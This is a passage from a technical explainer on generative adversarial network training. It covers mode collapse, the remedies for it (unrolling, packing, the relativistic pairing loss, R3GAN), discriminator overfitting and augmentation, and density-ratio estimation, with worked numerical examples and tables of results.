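A Nash equilibrium may therefore be the wrong target. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player moves first and anticipates the other's best response, which fits a generator that minimizes the maximum of V over discriminators. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that gradient training with a large enough but finite ratio of learning rates converges locally to a critical point exactly when that point is a sufficiently regular local Stackelberg equilibrium.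 The equilibrium of the unpenalized Dirac-GAN isn't regular enough, because V doesn't curve in ψ there.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can respond to the generator but is penalized for moving far. It ranges from the Nash equilibrium, when the penalty is infinite, to the full minimax solution, when there is no penalty. When they repeated the frozen-discriminator experiment but allowed this limited response, the images kept their quality. Training with the proximal objective also raised the Inception score, an older measure of image quality, from 5.12 to 5.72 for one cross-entropy GAN on CIFAR-10. Part of the gain may come from extra discriminator training, since the proximal version used 20 discriminator steps per generator step and the ordinary version used five.

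## Mode collapse and missing modes

Damping the oscillation lets training settle, but the generator can still end up producing samples that cover only part of the data. A mode is a peak of a distribution or, more loosely, a distinct group of examples, such as the sevens in a set of handwritten digits. Researchers use "mode collapse" both for a generator that repeats its outputs and for one that leaves out whole groups of examples.

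Goodfellow and colleagues called repetition "the Helvetica scenario" when they warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) point out that repetition and omission can each occur without the other. For example, a generator can draw every digit but only one version of each, or it can draw thousands of different threes but no sevens.

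According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare and partial collapse is common. Partial collapse can be hard to see. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) reports that when GANs were trained on digits in random colors, a lack of color variety was almost invisible in the samples.

Much of the evidence on missing modes comes from the StackedMNIST dataset, whose modes can be counted. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each color channel, which gives 1,000 equally likely combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in the generated images. The usual scores are the number of combinations that appear at least once and the KL divergence from the generator's distribution over combinations to the uniform distribution.

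### A detectable gap with no gradient

Suppose half of the data are photographs of cats and half are of dogs, and every image is clearly one or the other. The generator reproduces the distribution of cats exactly but never produces a dog. A set of 100 real and 100 generated images then contains 50 real cats, 50 real dogs and 100 generated cats. The optimal discriminator therefore outputs 50/150 = 1/3 for every cat and 1 for every dog.

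This discriminator is right 75% of the time, and the JSD is 0.216, so the gap is easy to detect. But every generated image is a cat, and the logit is log ½ = −0.693 for all cats, so its slope is zero at every generated sample and the generator gets no gradient. Changing the generator's loss doesn't help, because the saturating, non-saturating and log-ratio losses only multiply this slope by 1/3, 2/3 and 1 respectively.

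If the generator produces cats but no dogs, the discriminator's high output on dogs doesn't affect the generator's loss, which depends only on the discriminator's output on generated samples. Moving probability directly from cats to dogs would immediately lower the JSD. But gradient descent changes samples gradually, and the discriminator scores no image near a cat higher than the cat itself.

Overlapping modes change this very little. If we replace the cats and dogs with two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 6, and the generator matches the one at 0, the optimal logit now rises toward the missing mode, but its slope at x = 0 is only 9 × 10⁻⁸.

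The example explains why a generator might stay in this state, but not how it gets there.

### The preference built into the loss

One explanation for mode collapse is the choice of divergence. Training with the non-saturating loss approximately minimizes the softened reverse KL, which penalizes the generator only lightly for failing to cover some of the data. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey, attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL term in this loss.

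Goodfellow gave two reasons to doubt this. GANs trained to minimize KL(p || q), which penalizes omissions heavily, still produced only a few modes. GANs also often cover fewer modes than they have the capacity to represent, whereas the reverse KL favors covering as many as the model can. The first reason is weaker if those GANs used f-GAN's non-saturating variant, which replaces KL(p || q) with the reverse KL, but the second doesn't depend on which variant they used. In the example above, the softened reverse KL is 0.131 for the generator that produces only cats and 0 for one that matches the data, so adding dogs reduces even this divergence.

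Wasserstein GANs can drop modes too, although their loss doesn't approximate the reverse KL divergence. When Lin and colleagues trained a small WGAN with a gradient penalty on StackedMNIST, it covered 314 of the 1,000 modes on average.

The loss's preference can thus explain which data a generator omits when it can't represent everything, but not why it omits modes that it could represent.

### A generator that follows the current discriminator

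Another explanation for mode collapse is the order in which the two networks are optimized. In the minimax problem, the generator should do well against the best discriminator for its own distribution. During a generator step, however, the discriminator is fixed, and the generator's best response is to put all the probability on the point with the highest D. Metz and colleagues therefore describe each generator update as a partial collapse toward a single point. The discriminator then lowers its output there, and the generator moves elsewhere. Goodfellow describes the problem as swapping the minimum and the maximum. Simultaneous gradient descent doesn't clearly favor the minimax problem over the maximin problem, in which the generator responds to a given discriminator.

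Metz and colleagues observed this pursuit with data from eight Gaussians arranged in a circle. The generator moved from one Gaussian to another and never covered more than one at a time. They saw the same pattern on handwritten digits with a recurrent generator that drew each image column by column.

Their remedy, unrolling, makes the generator take the discriminator's reaction into account. For each generator update, the algorithm:

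1. computes K further training steps of the discriminator, starting from its current parameters;
2. evaluates the generator's loss with the resulting discriminator;
3. differentiates this loss through all K steps and updates the generator.

The actual discriminator then takes one ordinary step. The gradient in step 3 has two parts. The first is the usual gradient, computed with the future discriminator held fixed. The second measures how a change in the generator would alter that future discriminator. If the generator concentrates on one point, the discriminator will soon reject that point, so the second part of the gradient pushes the generator away from doing so.

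The Dirac-GAN from the previous section, where the generator outputs θ and the logit is ψx, shows the effect. Near the equilibrium, V is approximately −log 4 − ½ψθ. A discriminator step of size η would change ψ to ψ − ½ηθ, so with K = 1 the generator minimizes

−½ψθ + ¼ηθ²

up to a constant. The added term pulls θ toward the data at 0, and the eigenvalues acquire a real part of −η/4. Unrolling therefore damps the rotation.

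Training the discriminator for longer differs from unrolling because it leaves out the second part of the gradient, which comes from differentiating through the discriminator's steps. On the eight Gaussians, Metz and colleagues tried updating the generator against the future discriminator without this part, and it worked less well than full unrolling. With 10 unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight Gaussians.

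The table gives the average number of modes covered on StackedMNIST for different numbers of steps and different discriminator sizes relative to the generator.

| Discriminator size | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Enlarging the discriminator helped more than unrolling did. Metz and colleagues deliberately used small networks because models of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling. They suggest that unrolling works partly by increasing the discriminator's effective capacity.

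On CIFAR-10, samples from models trained with and without unrolling looked equally good. To compare coverage, "Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" took a set of training images and searched for the noise vector with which each model best reproduced each image. The model with 10 unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the model without unrolling for 0.6%. The computation for each update grows in proportion to the number of steps, which makes the method slow for large networks.

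### Local minima from a single decision boundary

A generator can also get stuck instead of continually moving in response to the discriminator. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) attributes this to local minima in the loss. The 2014 convergence argument relies on max V being convex in the generator's probabilities. Sun and colleagues instead study a finite set of generated points that can move, and the loss isn't convex in the positions of those points.

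One explanation of mode collapse is based on how the discriminator's decision boundary moves during training. Suppose the data are two points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated points start far from both. The generator moves its points across the boundary, near x₁. The discriminator then shifts the boundary to separate them from x₁ again, and the generator moves them back across it. Since the discriminator classifies every sample using the same boundary, both generated points can stay near x₁.

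With an unrestricted discriminator, the JSD is 0.216 when both generated points lie exactly on x₁, as in the cats-and-dogs example. To cover the data, one of them must move to x₂. As soon as that point leaves x₁, the discriminator can identify it as generated with certainty and the JSD rises to 0.347, so the collapsed arrangement is a strict local minimum. The JSD drops to 0 only when the point reaches x₂.

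For n distinct data points and n generated points, Sun and colleagues prove that there are nⁿ − n! such minima, which is nearly 10 billion when n is 10. They are the arrangements in which every generated point lies on a data point but at least two share one. The theorem also covers squared and hinge losses, and a version for network parameters holds if the networks are powerful enough.

They looked for this effect by training four-layer networks on 100 data points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. At iteration 2,800, the generated points were all near 0, and D was about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, the same values as in the cats-and-dogs example. The generator eventually escaped, and it did so sooner when the networks were wider.

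The theorem describes an extreme case, because the sudden rise in the JSD depends on a discriminator that can recognize a generated point however little it has moved, and a smooth network can't do that. Sun and colleagues also list conditions that can help training avoid or escape the bad minima: a good starting point, long training, wide networks and careful tuning. Their experiment confirms that training can get stuck in these minima in a small problem, but not that they cause most of the missing modes in image generators.

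### Judging samples in groups

A discriminator that processes each image separately can't detect whether the generator has produced the same image a hundred times. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes how all the outputs then move toward whichever point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. The paper proposes minibatch discrimination, which adds a layer that measures how similar each sample's features are to those of the other samples in the batch. The discriminator still classifies individual samples but uses these similarities as extra information.

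*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) simplifies the idea by computing the standard deviation of the features across the batch and giving the result to the discriminator as an extra feature map. A batch of near-duplicates has a low standard deviation. This change had only a small effect on coverage. Huang and colleagues report that it raised the number of StackedMNIST modes covered from 857 to 881.

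PacGAN, the method of Lin and colleagues, instead joins m samples from the same source and has the discriminator classify the whole pack as real or generated. Only the discriminator's input layer needs to be larger. The discriminator compares the distributions of packs, which penalizes missing modes more heavily than other errors.

Suppose the data are uniform on [0, 1]. One generator is uniform on [0.2, 1], so it misses a fifth of the data. A second generator covers the whole interval, but with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, so the best possible discriminator classifies single samples with 60% accuracy in each case.

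When samples are drawn in pairs, the generator with the gap produces only pairs in which both values are above 0.2. Real pairs meet this condition with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The generator can't produce the other 36% of real pairs, so the total variation is 0.36. The misweighted generator has density 0.36 where both values are in the lower half, 0.84 where they are in different halves and 1.96 where both are in the upper half. Only the last of these exceeds the real density of 1, so the total variation is ¼ × (1.96 − 1) = 0.24.

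| Samples per pack | Misses a fifth of the data | Misweights the halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.339 |

Lin and colleagues generalize this by saying that a generator has (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of outcomes has probability at least δ under the data and at most ε under the generator. The generator with the gap has (0, 0.2)-mode collapse, while the misweighted one has only (0.12, 0.2). They prove that if the total variation for single samples is τ, the total variation for packs of m is at most 1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ. The generator with the gap reaches this maximum. Generators with strong mode collapse lie near the top of the possible range, above those without it.

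The theorems use total variation, which corresponds to the error rate. For cross-entropy, the same technique gives only loose bounds, but one worked example with the JSD shows the same pattern. Because total variation is symmetric, packing also penalizes generators that put too much probability on some region.

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily give the generator a better direction. *ComGAN* (2023) shows that the optimal logit for a pack is the sum of the ordinary logits of its samples, so its slope at each sample is the same as without packing. Packing changes only the weight that the loss applies to that slope. In the cats-and-dogs example, the optimal logit is 2 log ½ for every pair of cats, so its slope is still zero. Packing must therefore help in some other way once a mode is entirely missing, probably because a real, imperfect discriminator can learn to detect missing variety more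 easily from packs.

In experiments, packing helped a great deal. Lin and colleagues added it to a DCGAN that covered 79 StackedMNIST modes on average, and packs of two raised this to 1,000 in all ten runs. That comparison may flatter the method, because they updated the generator twice for each discriminator update, which invites the Helvetica scenario. They also repeated the experiment of Metz and colleagues with small discriminators:

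| Method | Discriminator one quarter of generator | Discriminator one half of generator |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 488 |
| Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of 2 | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of 4 | 667 | 820 |

The unrolling figures come from Metz and colleagues. Packing had a clear advantage with the smaller discriminator and almost none with the larger one. It also raised the small WGAN's coverage from 314 modes to 928. Minibatch discrimination was erratic, covered only 25 modes in the first experiment, and needed far more parameters than packing.

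### The relativistic pairing loss

Packing puts samples from the same source together. The relativistic pairing loss compares a real sample with a generated one. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, applied the sigmoid, written σ, to the difference between their logits:

discriminator loss = −E[log σ(s(x) − s(G(z)))]
generator loss = −E[log σ(s(G(z)) − s(x))]

The output σ(s(x) − s(G(z))) estimates the probability that the real sample is more realistic than the generated one. If the logits are 2 for the real sample and 1 for the generated one, the output is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the output. The generator therefore can't reduce its loss by pushing its samples past a fixed threshold, since they have to score higher than real samples.

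Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that an ordinary discriminator ignores the fact that half of its samples are generated. If generated samples come to look as real as the data, the discriminator's output on real samples should fall toward ½. But in an ordinary GAN, a generator step raises the output on generated samples without changing it on real ones. The pairing loss applies a sigmoid to the difference between the logits of a real and a generated sample, so raising the generated sample's logit lowers the output for the real sample paired with it. Wasserstein GANs already use a difference between real and generated scores, but without the sigmoid.

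Sun and colleagues independently proposed the same loss to remove the bad local minima. They prove that from any arrangement of the generated points, some path leads to full coverage without increasing the loss. Their theorem assumes that each generated point keeps the same real partner, whereas training pairs the samples at random. This difference matters in the two-point case. The table shows how far the best discriminator can lower its mean loss below log 2. For the classic loss, this reduction is the JSD.

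| Position of the generated points | Classic loss | Pairing loss, fixed partners | Pairing loss, random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both away from the data | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One on its partner, one away from the data | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.520 |
| Both on the same data point | 0.216 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| One on each data point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed partners, a collapsed generator can move one point away without raising the value, which stays at 0.347 until the point reaches the missing data. Sun and colleagues note that an algorithm may not be able to follow such a path even though it exists. With random partners, the value first rises from 0.347 to 0.520, so the collapsed arrangement is a local minimum again. The pairing loss doesn't fix the cats-and-dogs example either, because the optimal logit is still the same for all cats.

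So the landscape theorem can't fully explain any benefit in actual training, and the case for the loss rests on experiments. In the two-cluster problem, the pairing loss escaped from collapse about three times as fast as the classic loss. Sun and colleagues also compared the losses on CIFAR-10, using FID:

| Network | Classic loss | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 49.1 | 33.8 |
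| Standard convolutional, spectral normalization | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| ResNet, spectral normalization | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| ResNet with a quarter of the channels, spectral normalization | 45.2 | 31.3 |

Spectral normalization limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights. When it was used, the pairing loss had only a small advantage unless the networks were narrow. On STL-10, another image dataset, the classic loss was slightly better without spectral normalization (FID 50.4 against 52.5). FID combines image quality and coverage in one score, so these results don't isolate missing modes. In the experiments on unbalanced data, which test for missing modes more directly, the classic loss led to mode collapse, while the pairing loss approximately reproduced the proportions in the data.

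### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined the pairing loss with the R1 and R2 gradient penalties in their image generator, R3GAN. Before building the full model, they tested the loss on StackedMNIST with a small ResNet that had no normalization layers.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
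| Pairing | R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |
| Classic | R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |

The generator trained with the classic loss also produced some of the modes it covered far more often than others. If it had produced 693 modes equally often, the KL divergence would have been only log(1000/693) = 0.367.

With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient at generated samples exploded early in training, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent this. The local convergence guarantee doesn't cover this period. R1 acts only at real samples, so it does little to control the gradient at generated samples while the two are still far apart, whereas R2 controls that gradient directly.

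This experiment separates stability from coverage better than the earlier ones. The classic loss with both penalties trained stably but still missed 307 modes, so preventing divergence isn't enough to ensure full coverage. Replacing the loss while keeping the penalties recovered all the missing modes. But the result comes from one small network on an artificial dataset, where network size alone can decide whether a GAN covers every mode.

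The full R3GAN also covered all 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.029. StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator from 2020, covered 940 with a divergence of 0.42. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75 at 256 × 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

Most of the FID improvement came from the architecture. In shorter training runs, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modernizing the networks then lowered it to 7.05. A few GANs have a lower FID on FFHQ than R3GAN, including StyleGAN-XL at 2.19, but their discriminators use a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without making the images look better to people.

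Recall measures coverage more directly. It is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones in a feature space. On FFHQ, R3GAN's recall was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it was 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

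### Coverage as the training objective

In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) still call mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training and warn that a low FID can hide it. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, StyleGAN-XL had the best FID but a lower recall than all but one of the other models.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
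| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 1.86 | 0.674 | 0.467 |
| EDM (diffusion) | 1.96 | 0.675 | 0.618 |
| Consistency model, trained directly (one step) | 8.79 | 0.702 | 0.419 |
| Their model (IMLE) | 3.97 | 0.896 | 0.773 |

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues train their model with implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), which has no discriminator. Training generates a large pool of samples, finds the one nearest to each training image and moves it closer to that image. In the cats-and-dogs example, every real dog would pull its nearest generated cat toward it, which gives the generator the direction that a GAN's discriminator doesn't provide. They say this makes mode collapse impossible by design. But IMLE only ensures that some generated sample lies near each training image, not that the generator produces each kind of image often enough. Their recall scores also use the training images as the reference,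 which favors a method that pulls its samples toward those images.

They also replaced the part of the generator that turns noise into a style vector with a network that refines the vector over several passes. In StyleGAN2-ADA, which trains with an ordinary discriminator, this change raised recall on photographs of animal faces from 0.507 to 0.565 and lowered the FID from 4.99 to 4.79. Some of the missing variety in that GAN therefore came from the generator's architecture rather than the adversarial loss.

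## Discriminators trained on finite data

In practice, a discriminator learns from a finite set of real examples, whereas the theory of the optimal discriminator assumes that it learns from the full data distribution. A discriminator with too much capacity for the number of real examples can memorize them, while one with too little capacity can fail to detect large differences between the generator's distribution and the data.

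### Memorized training images

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images of a requested class, on ImageNet photographs. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training and jumped when training collapsed. They suspected memorization, so they measured what share of real images discriminators from before the collapse labelled real. The share was above 98% for training images but only 50–55% for unseen validation images. None of their regularization methods changed this. BigGAN uses a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, but both losses give little or no gradient on samples that the discriminator classifies correctly with confidence.

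Brock and colleagues call the validation result no better than random guessing, which would be true if the discriminator also labelled half of the generated images real. But its loss could approach zero only if it correctly classified nearly all the generated images, which were new at every step. A discriminator that labels 52% of unseen real images and 2% of generated ones "real" has a balanced accuracy of 75%, so it has learned something that applies beyond its training set. This would also explain why the validation accuracy was not 0%, as it would be if the discriminator had only memorized its training images and rejected all others. That question was raised in an online discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*

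A discriminator can memorize the training images without the generator copying them. When Brock and colleagues searched the training set for the images closest to BigGAN's samples, the closest ones were visibly different. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), which tests generative models in general, likewise distinguishes copying from overfitting. An overfitted model's samples can depend detectably on its training images without reproducing any of them.

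Brock and colleagues suggest that memorization could also destabilize training. Once the discriminator is confident about every real training image, only generated images still change it, and they push its outputs down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images and receives a large correction. This would explain the sudden spikes that Brock and colleagues saw in the discriminator's weights. But using a smaller discriminator or dropout, which should both reduce memorization, made the results worse. An R1 penalty of strength 10 prevented collapse but lowered the Inception score by 45%.

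More data helped. Training on 292 million images from the JFT-300M dataset stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. At 2,048 images per batch, 500,000 batches are only 3.5 passes through those images, so the discriminator has little opportunity to memorize them.

### Training with a few thousand images

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, measured how overfitting depends on the size of the training set. They trained StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, which contains 70,000 face photographs, or 140,000 with mirror images. The FID fell in the same way at the start of every run but eventually began to rise, sooner with smaller subsets. The discriminator's logits for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and the FID began to rise once they overlapped too little. The logits for held-out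 faces moved toward those for generated faces. By then the discriminator relied on only a few features, so the generator could score well with nonsensical images.

The usual remedy for an overfitted classifier is to augment its training data, for example by rotating or recolouring the images. In a GAN, augmenting only the real images teaches the generator to produce rotated or recoloured images. Karras and colleagues instead augment every image the discriminator sees, real or generated, when updating either network. The generator then learns the correct distribution as long as any two distributions that differ before augmentation still differ after it.

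In the running example, with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.6), suppose the augmentation swaps A and B with probability 0.3. Then p becomes (0.62, 0.38) and q becomes (0.46, 0.54). The total variation falls from 0.4 to 0.16, which makes the discriminator's task harder, but the augmented distributions still match only if p = q. If the swap had probability ½, every distribution would become (½, ½) and the discriminator could not distinguish p from q. Similarly, rotating every image by a random multiple of 90° hides which way up the faces should be, but the discriminator can still learn this if some images are left unrotated. In experiments, generated faces stayed upright when the probability of applying the rotation was below about 0.85.

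Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) adjusts this probability during training. It averages the sign of the discriminator's logit over training images, which gives 0 if the discriminator labels half of them real and 1 if it labels all of them real. ADA augments more often when the average exceeds 0.6, meaning the discriminator labels more than 80% of the training images real, and less often when the average is below 0.6.

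FID becomes unreliable when there are few real images. In a simulation, a generator that only reproduced 1,000 training faces had the same FID as a model trained on them with ADA. The table therefore includes the kernel Inception distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland et al., 2018) defines as the squared MMD between Inception features. KID has an unbiased estimator, and lower values are better.

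| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID × 1,000 without ADA | KID × 1,000 with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

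ADA helped even on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, lowering the FID of a class-conditional model from 6.96 to 3.49. Further tuning lowered it to 2.42. With 140,000 face images, however, every type of augmentation made the results worse. As with BigGAN, shrinking the discriminator generally hurt quality and did not prevent overfitting.

With 2,000 faces, ADA raised the augmentation probability beyond the safe range, and the FID began to worsen once that probability passed about 0.5. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that ADA eliminated overfitting even on small datasets.

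Recent work gives the same diagnosis and mostly extends these remedies. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) traces the overfitting to a shortage of real images. It lists further remedies, such as label noise and extra penalties on the discriminator, but warns that these don't work when some classes are much rarer than others. *A Turn Toward Better Alignment* (2025) lists augmentation and regularization as the main approaches. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) varies the images' features instead of their pixels, citing a proof that rotating or cropping images can mislead the generator.

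### A few images that fool every small discriminator

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied the opposite problem, a discriminator that is too weak. They proved that a generator with a limited set of outputs can fool every discriminator with a bounded number of parameters.

Suppose the discriminator can only choose among 1,000 fixed classifiers, and the generator produces only m images, drawn at random from the data, each equally often. For any one classifier, the share of images labeled real differs between the generator and the data by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2 exp(−2m × 0.05²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. At m = 1,521, this is less than one in 1,000, so the probability that at least one of the 1,000 classifiers has a difference that large is less than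 1. Some set of 1,521 images must therefore keep the difference within 0.05 for all 1,000 classifiers, however varied the data are. For a million classifiers, 2,902 images are enough, because the required m grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

A neural network has infinitely many parameter settings, but nearby settings give almost the same classifier, so a finite grid of settings can represent them all. The size of this grid grows roughly exponentially with the number of parameters n, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to n. The resulting condition is

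m ≥ c n Δ² log(L L_φ n/ε)/ε²

Here c is a universal constant, and L bounds how strongly the discriminator's output responds to its parameters. The theorem replaces the logarithm in V with a function φ whose magnitude is at most Δ and whose slope is at most L_φ. If m satisfies the condition, with probability at least 1 − exp(−n), no discriminator in the class can raise V by more than ε above its chance value. The generator therefore needs only about n/ε² different images, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the equilibrium value. More real examples don't help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size.

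The bound does not show that training finds such a generator, and it still allows a great deal of variety. BigGAN's discriminator for 128 × 128 images has 88 million parameters, so with ε = 0.1, n/ε² is already 8.8 billion images.

The same inequality also guards against memorization. If the number of training examples, m, satisfies it, V on the training samples is close to its true value for every discriminator in the class. BigGAN was far from satisfying it on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. With an unrestricted discriminator, no finite number of examples is enough, because the JSD between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is log 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a GAN needs both enough data for the discriminator to generalize and a discriminator rich enough to detect the features that matter. These requirements conflict when the dataset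 is fixed.

### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether trained generators really do produce a limited set of images. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator produces N images with equal probability, a batch of about √N images is likely to contain a duplicate. The test works as follows:

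1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Judge by eye whether any pair is a duplicate.
4. Repeat with other batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, estimate that the generator produces about s² different images.

A DCGAN trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, reached this point at 400 images per batch, which suggests it can produce about 160,000 different faces. A variant called ALI reached it at 1,000, which suggests a million. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for ships and birds, so the estimates range from 2,500 to 250,000 images per class. These generators lacked variety, but they were not simply copying, since the duplicates did not closely match any training image.

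Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion to the number of discriminator parameters before levelling off. This agrees with the theory, but they called the experiment a crude first test.

The estimate can be misleading when some images are much more common than others. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time, that image appears at least twice in 61% of batches of 20, even if the rest of its output never repeats. The test also depends on what counts as a duplicate. CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, so a random sample of 400 real photographs from it would contain about seven pairs showing the same person. Bińkowski and colleagues consider the test too subjective for reliable comparisons unless the judge doesn't know which model produced the images.

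### Accurate classification with a poor density ratio

A discriminator can classify nearly all samples correctly, including new ones, and still estimate the density ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). They observed it whenever KL(p || q) exceeded about 20.

With p = N(0, 1) and q = N(6, 1) again, the optimal logit is 18 − 6x and KL(p || q) is 18. A classifier with the logit 36 − 12x makes the same decision on every sample. At x = 6, it gives the density ratio as exp(−36) instead of exp(−18), too small by a factor of 66 million. But its expected cross-entropy is only 0.0052, compared with 0.0039 for the optimal classifier, because most samples lie so far from the boundary at x = 3 that both classifiers have almost no loss on them. With 10,000 samples from each source, only about 27 fall on the wrong side,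 and the estimate of the slope depends mainly on those and others near the boundary.

If we move q to N(10, 1), KL(p || q) rises to 50 and the optimal logit is 50 − 10x. There is a 99.4% chance that none of the 20,000 samples falls on the wrong side of x = 5. In that case, a logit of the form a(5 − x) classifies every sample correctly for any positive a, and a larger a always lowers the loss, so the best fit to the samples has an infinite slope. Training can make the logit steeper, and the generator's non-saturating gradient larger, with almost no change in the discriminator's accuracy or loss.

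Rhodes and colleagues showed that a finite sample alone can cause the problem. They used a one-parameter classifier to distinguish a very narrow Gaussian from a wide one. The classifier could represent the true density ratio exactly, and they searched a grid for the best parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the true value, and exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

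Their remedy is to insert intermediate distributions between p and q, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results:

p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q)

For Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, the intermediate ones could be centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each of the five neighbouring pairs then has a KL divergence of only 2, and the five optimal logits add up to 50 − 10x. For real data, Rhodes and colleagues mix samples from p and q to create the intermediate ones. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) develops a faster way to learn the ratio along such a path and tests it on Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every coordinate.

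*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates 2p/(p + q), which is twice the optimal D, rather than p/q. This quantity stays between 0 and 2 even where p/q is enormous, which avoids the hardest part of estimating p/q, but it cannot recover the size of extreme ratios.

Errors in the density ratio matter most when someone uses the ratio directly. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ding, Wang and Welch, 2019) describes methods that use the discriminator's density ratio to filter out unrealistic samples after training. Because a GAN's own discriminator may be far from optimal, these methods first train it further or calibrate it with held-out real images. In physics, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists similar checks, including calibration and comparing several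 separately trained networks.

### Bias in the generator's gradient

Each generator step uses a random batch, which makes the gradient noisy. For a fixed discriminator, this noise averages out. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this under mild conditions for Wasserstein and MMD losses, but they show that learning the critic from samples biases the gradient.

Suppose the data are N(0, 1) and the generator produces N(0.1, 1). The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1, and its derivative with respect to the generator's mean is 1. The best critic is f(x) = −x, but its sign has to be estimated from samples. With 100 real and 100 generated samples, comparing their averages gives the wrong sign 24% of the time. The critic is then f(x) = x, which reverses the gradient. The average gradient over many such critics is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, about half the correct value. A larger batch in the generator's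 step doesn't change this average, but training the critic on 1,000 samples from each source raises it to 0.97.

On new data, an imperfect discriminator underestimates the divergence on average. The size of this shortfall usually depends on the generator, so it also distorts the generator's gradient. The theorems of Bińkowski and colleagues cover Wasserstein and MMD GANs, but this argument applies to cross-entropy too. In an earlier example, p and q were both (0.8, 0.2), so the true JSD was 0, and the discriminator was fitted to ten real and ten generated outcomes. Its training loss implied a JSD of 0.032, while its expected loss on new outcomes is 0.728, which implies a JSD of −0.035.

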